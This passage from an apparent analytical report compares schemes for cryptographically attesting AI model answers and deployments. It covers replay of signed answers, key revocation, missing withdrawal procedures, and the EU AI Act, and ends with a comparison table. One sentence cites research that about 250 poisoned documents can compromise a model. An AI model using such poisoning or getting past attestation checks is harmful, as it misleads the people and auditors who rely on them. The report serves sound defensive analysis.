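Suppose a server signs an answer about refunds at 10:00, and someone passes it to another customer's software at 10:04. That software hasn't seen the nonce before and the answer is only 240 seconds old, so the answer passes both the nonce and age checks. The signed text can also contain a hash of the original question. If it does, and the second customer asked something else, the software could detect the replay by comparing that hash with a hash of the new question.

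The statements about the model and its deployment have no expiry date. Sharif provides a way to revoke the keys that sign answers, but not to withdraw a model. If a developer found a dangerous fault in snapshot A, every signature in its chain would still verify. The signatures would also verify if the training record contained a mistake. The record can state that a screening found no poisoned documents, and there is no procedure for correcting that statement if some are found later. Such a discovery could matter a great deal, as the draft cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model.

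Under the draft, a provider whose signing key is stolen immediately removes it from the list of keys on its website and publishes a signed notice. A client that downloads the list for every answer will notice the missing key at once, but the draft sets no limit on how old a saved copy may be. Providers replace other keys at least once a month, and a replaced key should stay on the list for another 30 days so that people can still check recent answers.

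Some details would need more work before anyone could build the system. The client has to reconstruct the signed text from the answer and its web headers, but the headers omit the model version and deployment identifier, which the signed text includes. The procedure for regulatory audits also begins with the check meant for new answers, so an auditor looking at a month-old answer would have to replace the recommended 300-second limit with a much longer one.

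### How the terms compare

| Scheme | Stage | How long does it last? | What ends it early? | How does a relying party learn? | Could an old copy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; main requirements start in 2027 and 2028 | Up to four or five years, then reassessment | Withdrawal, suspension or restriction | By asking; no required public notice of withdrawal | Yes, until it expires |
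| Saparning | Specification | Until an expiry date; no length given | Incidents, faulty evidence, changes to the system or new thresholds | Public log or online query | Yes, if the customer doesn't check or sees an old log |
| Tan and colleagues | Design with planned tests | No limit given | No procedure given | No procedure given | Yes, if the hash matches |
| Hillier | Individual Internet-Draft | Covers a past period; no expiry date required | Revocation or a newer record | Public registry | Yes, if the customer doesn't check the registry |
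| Sharif, model and deployment | Expired Internet-Draft | No expiry date | No procedure given | No procedure given | Yes |
| Sharif, single answer | Expired Internet-Draft | 300 seconds recommended | Removal of the signing key | Provider's list of keys | Briefly, if the nonce is new to the client and the question matches |

None of the four technical proposals reports a working system, whereas Attestable Audits at least had a prototype.
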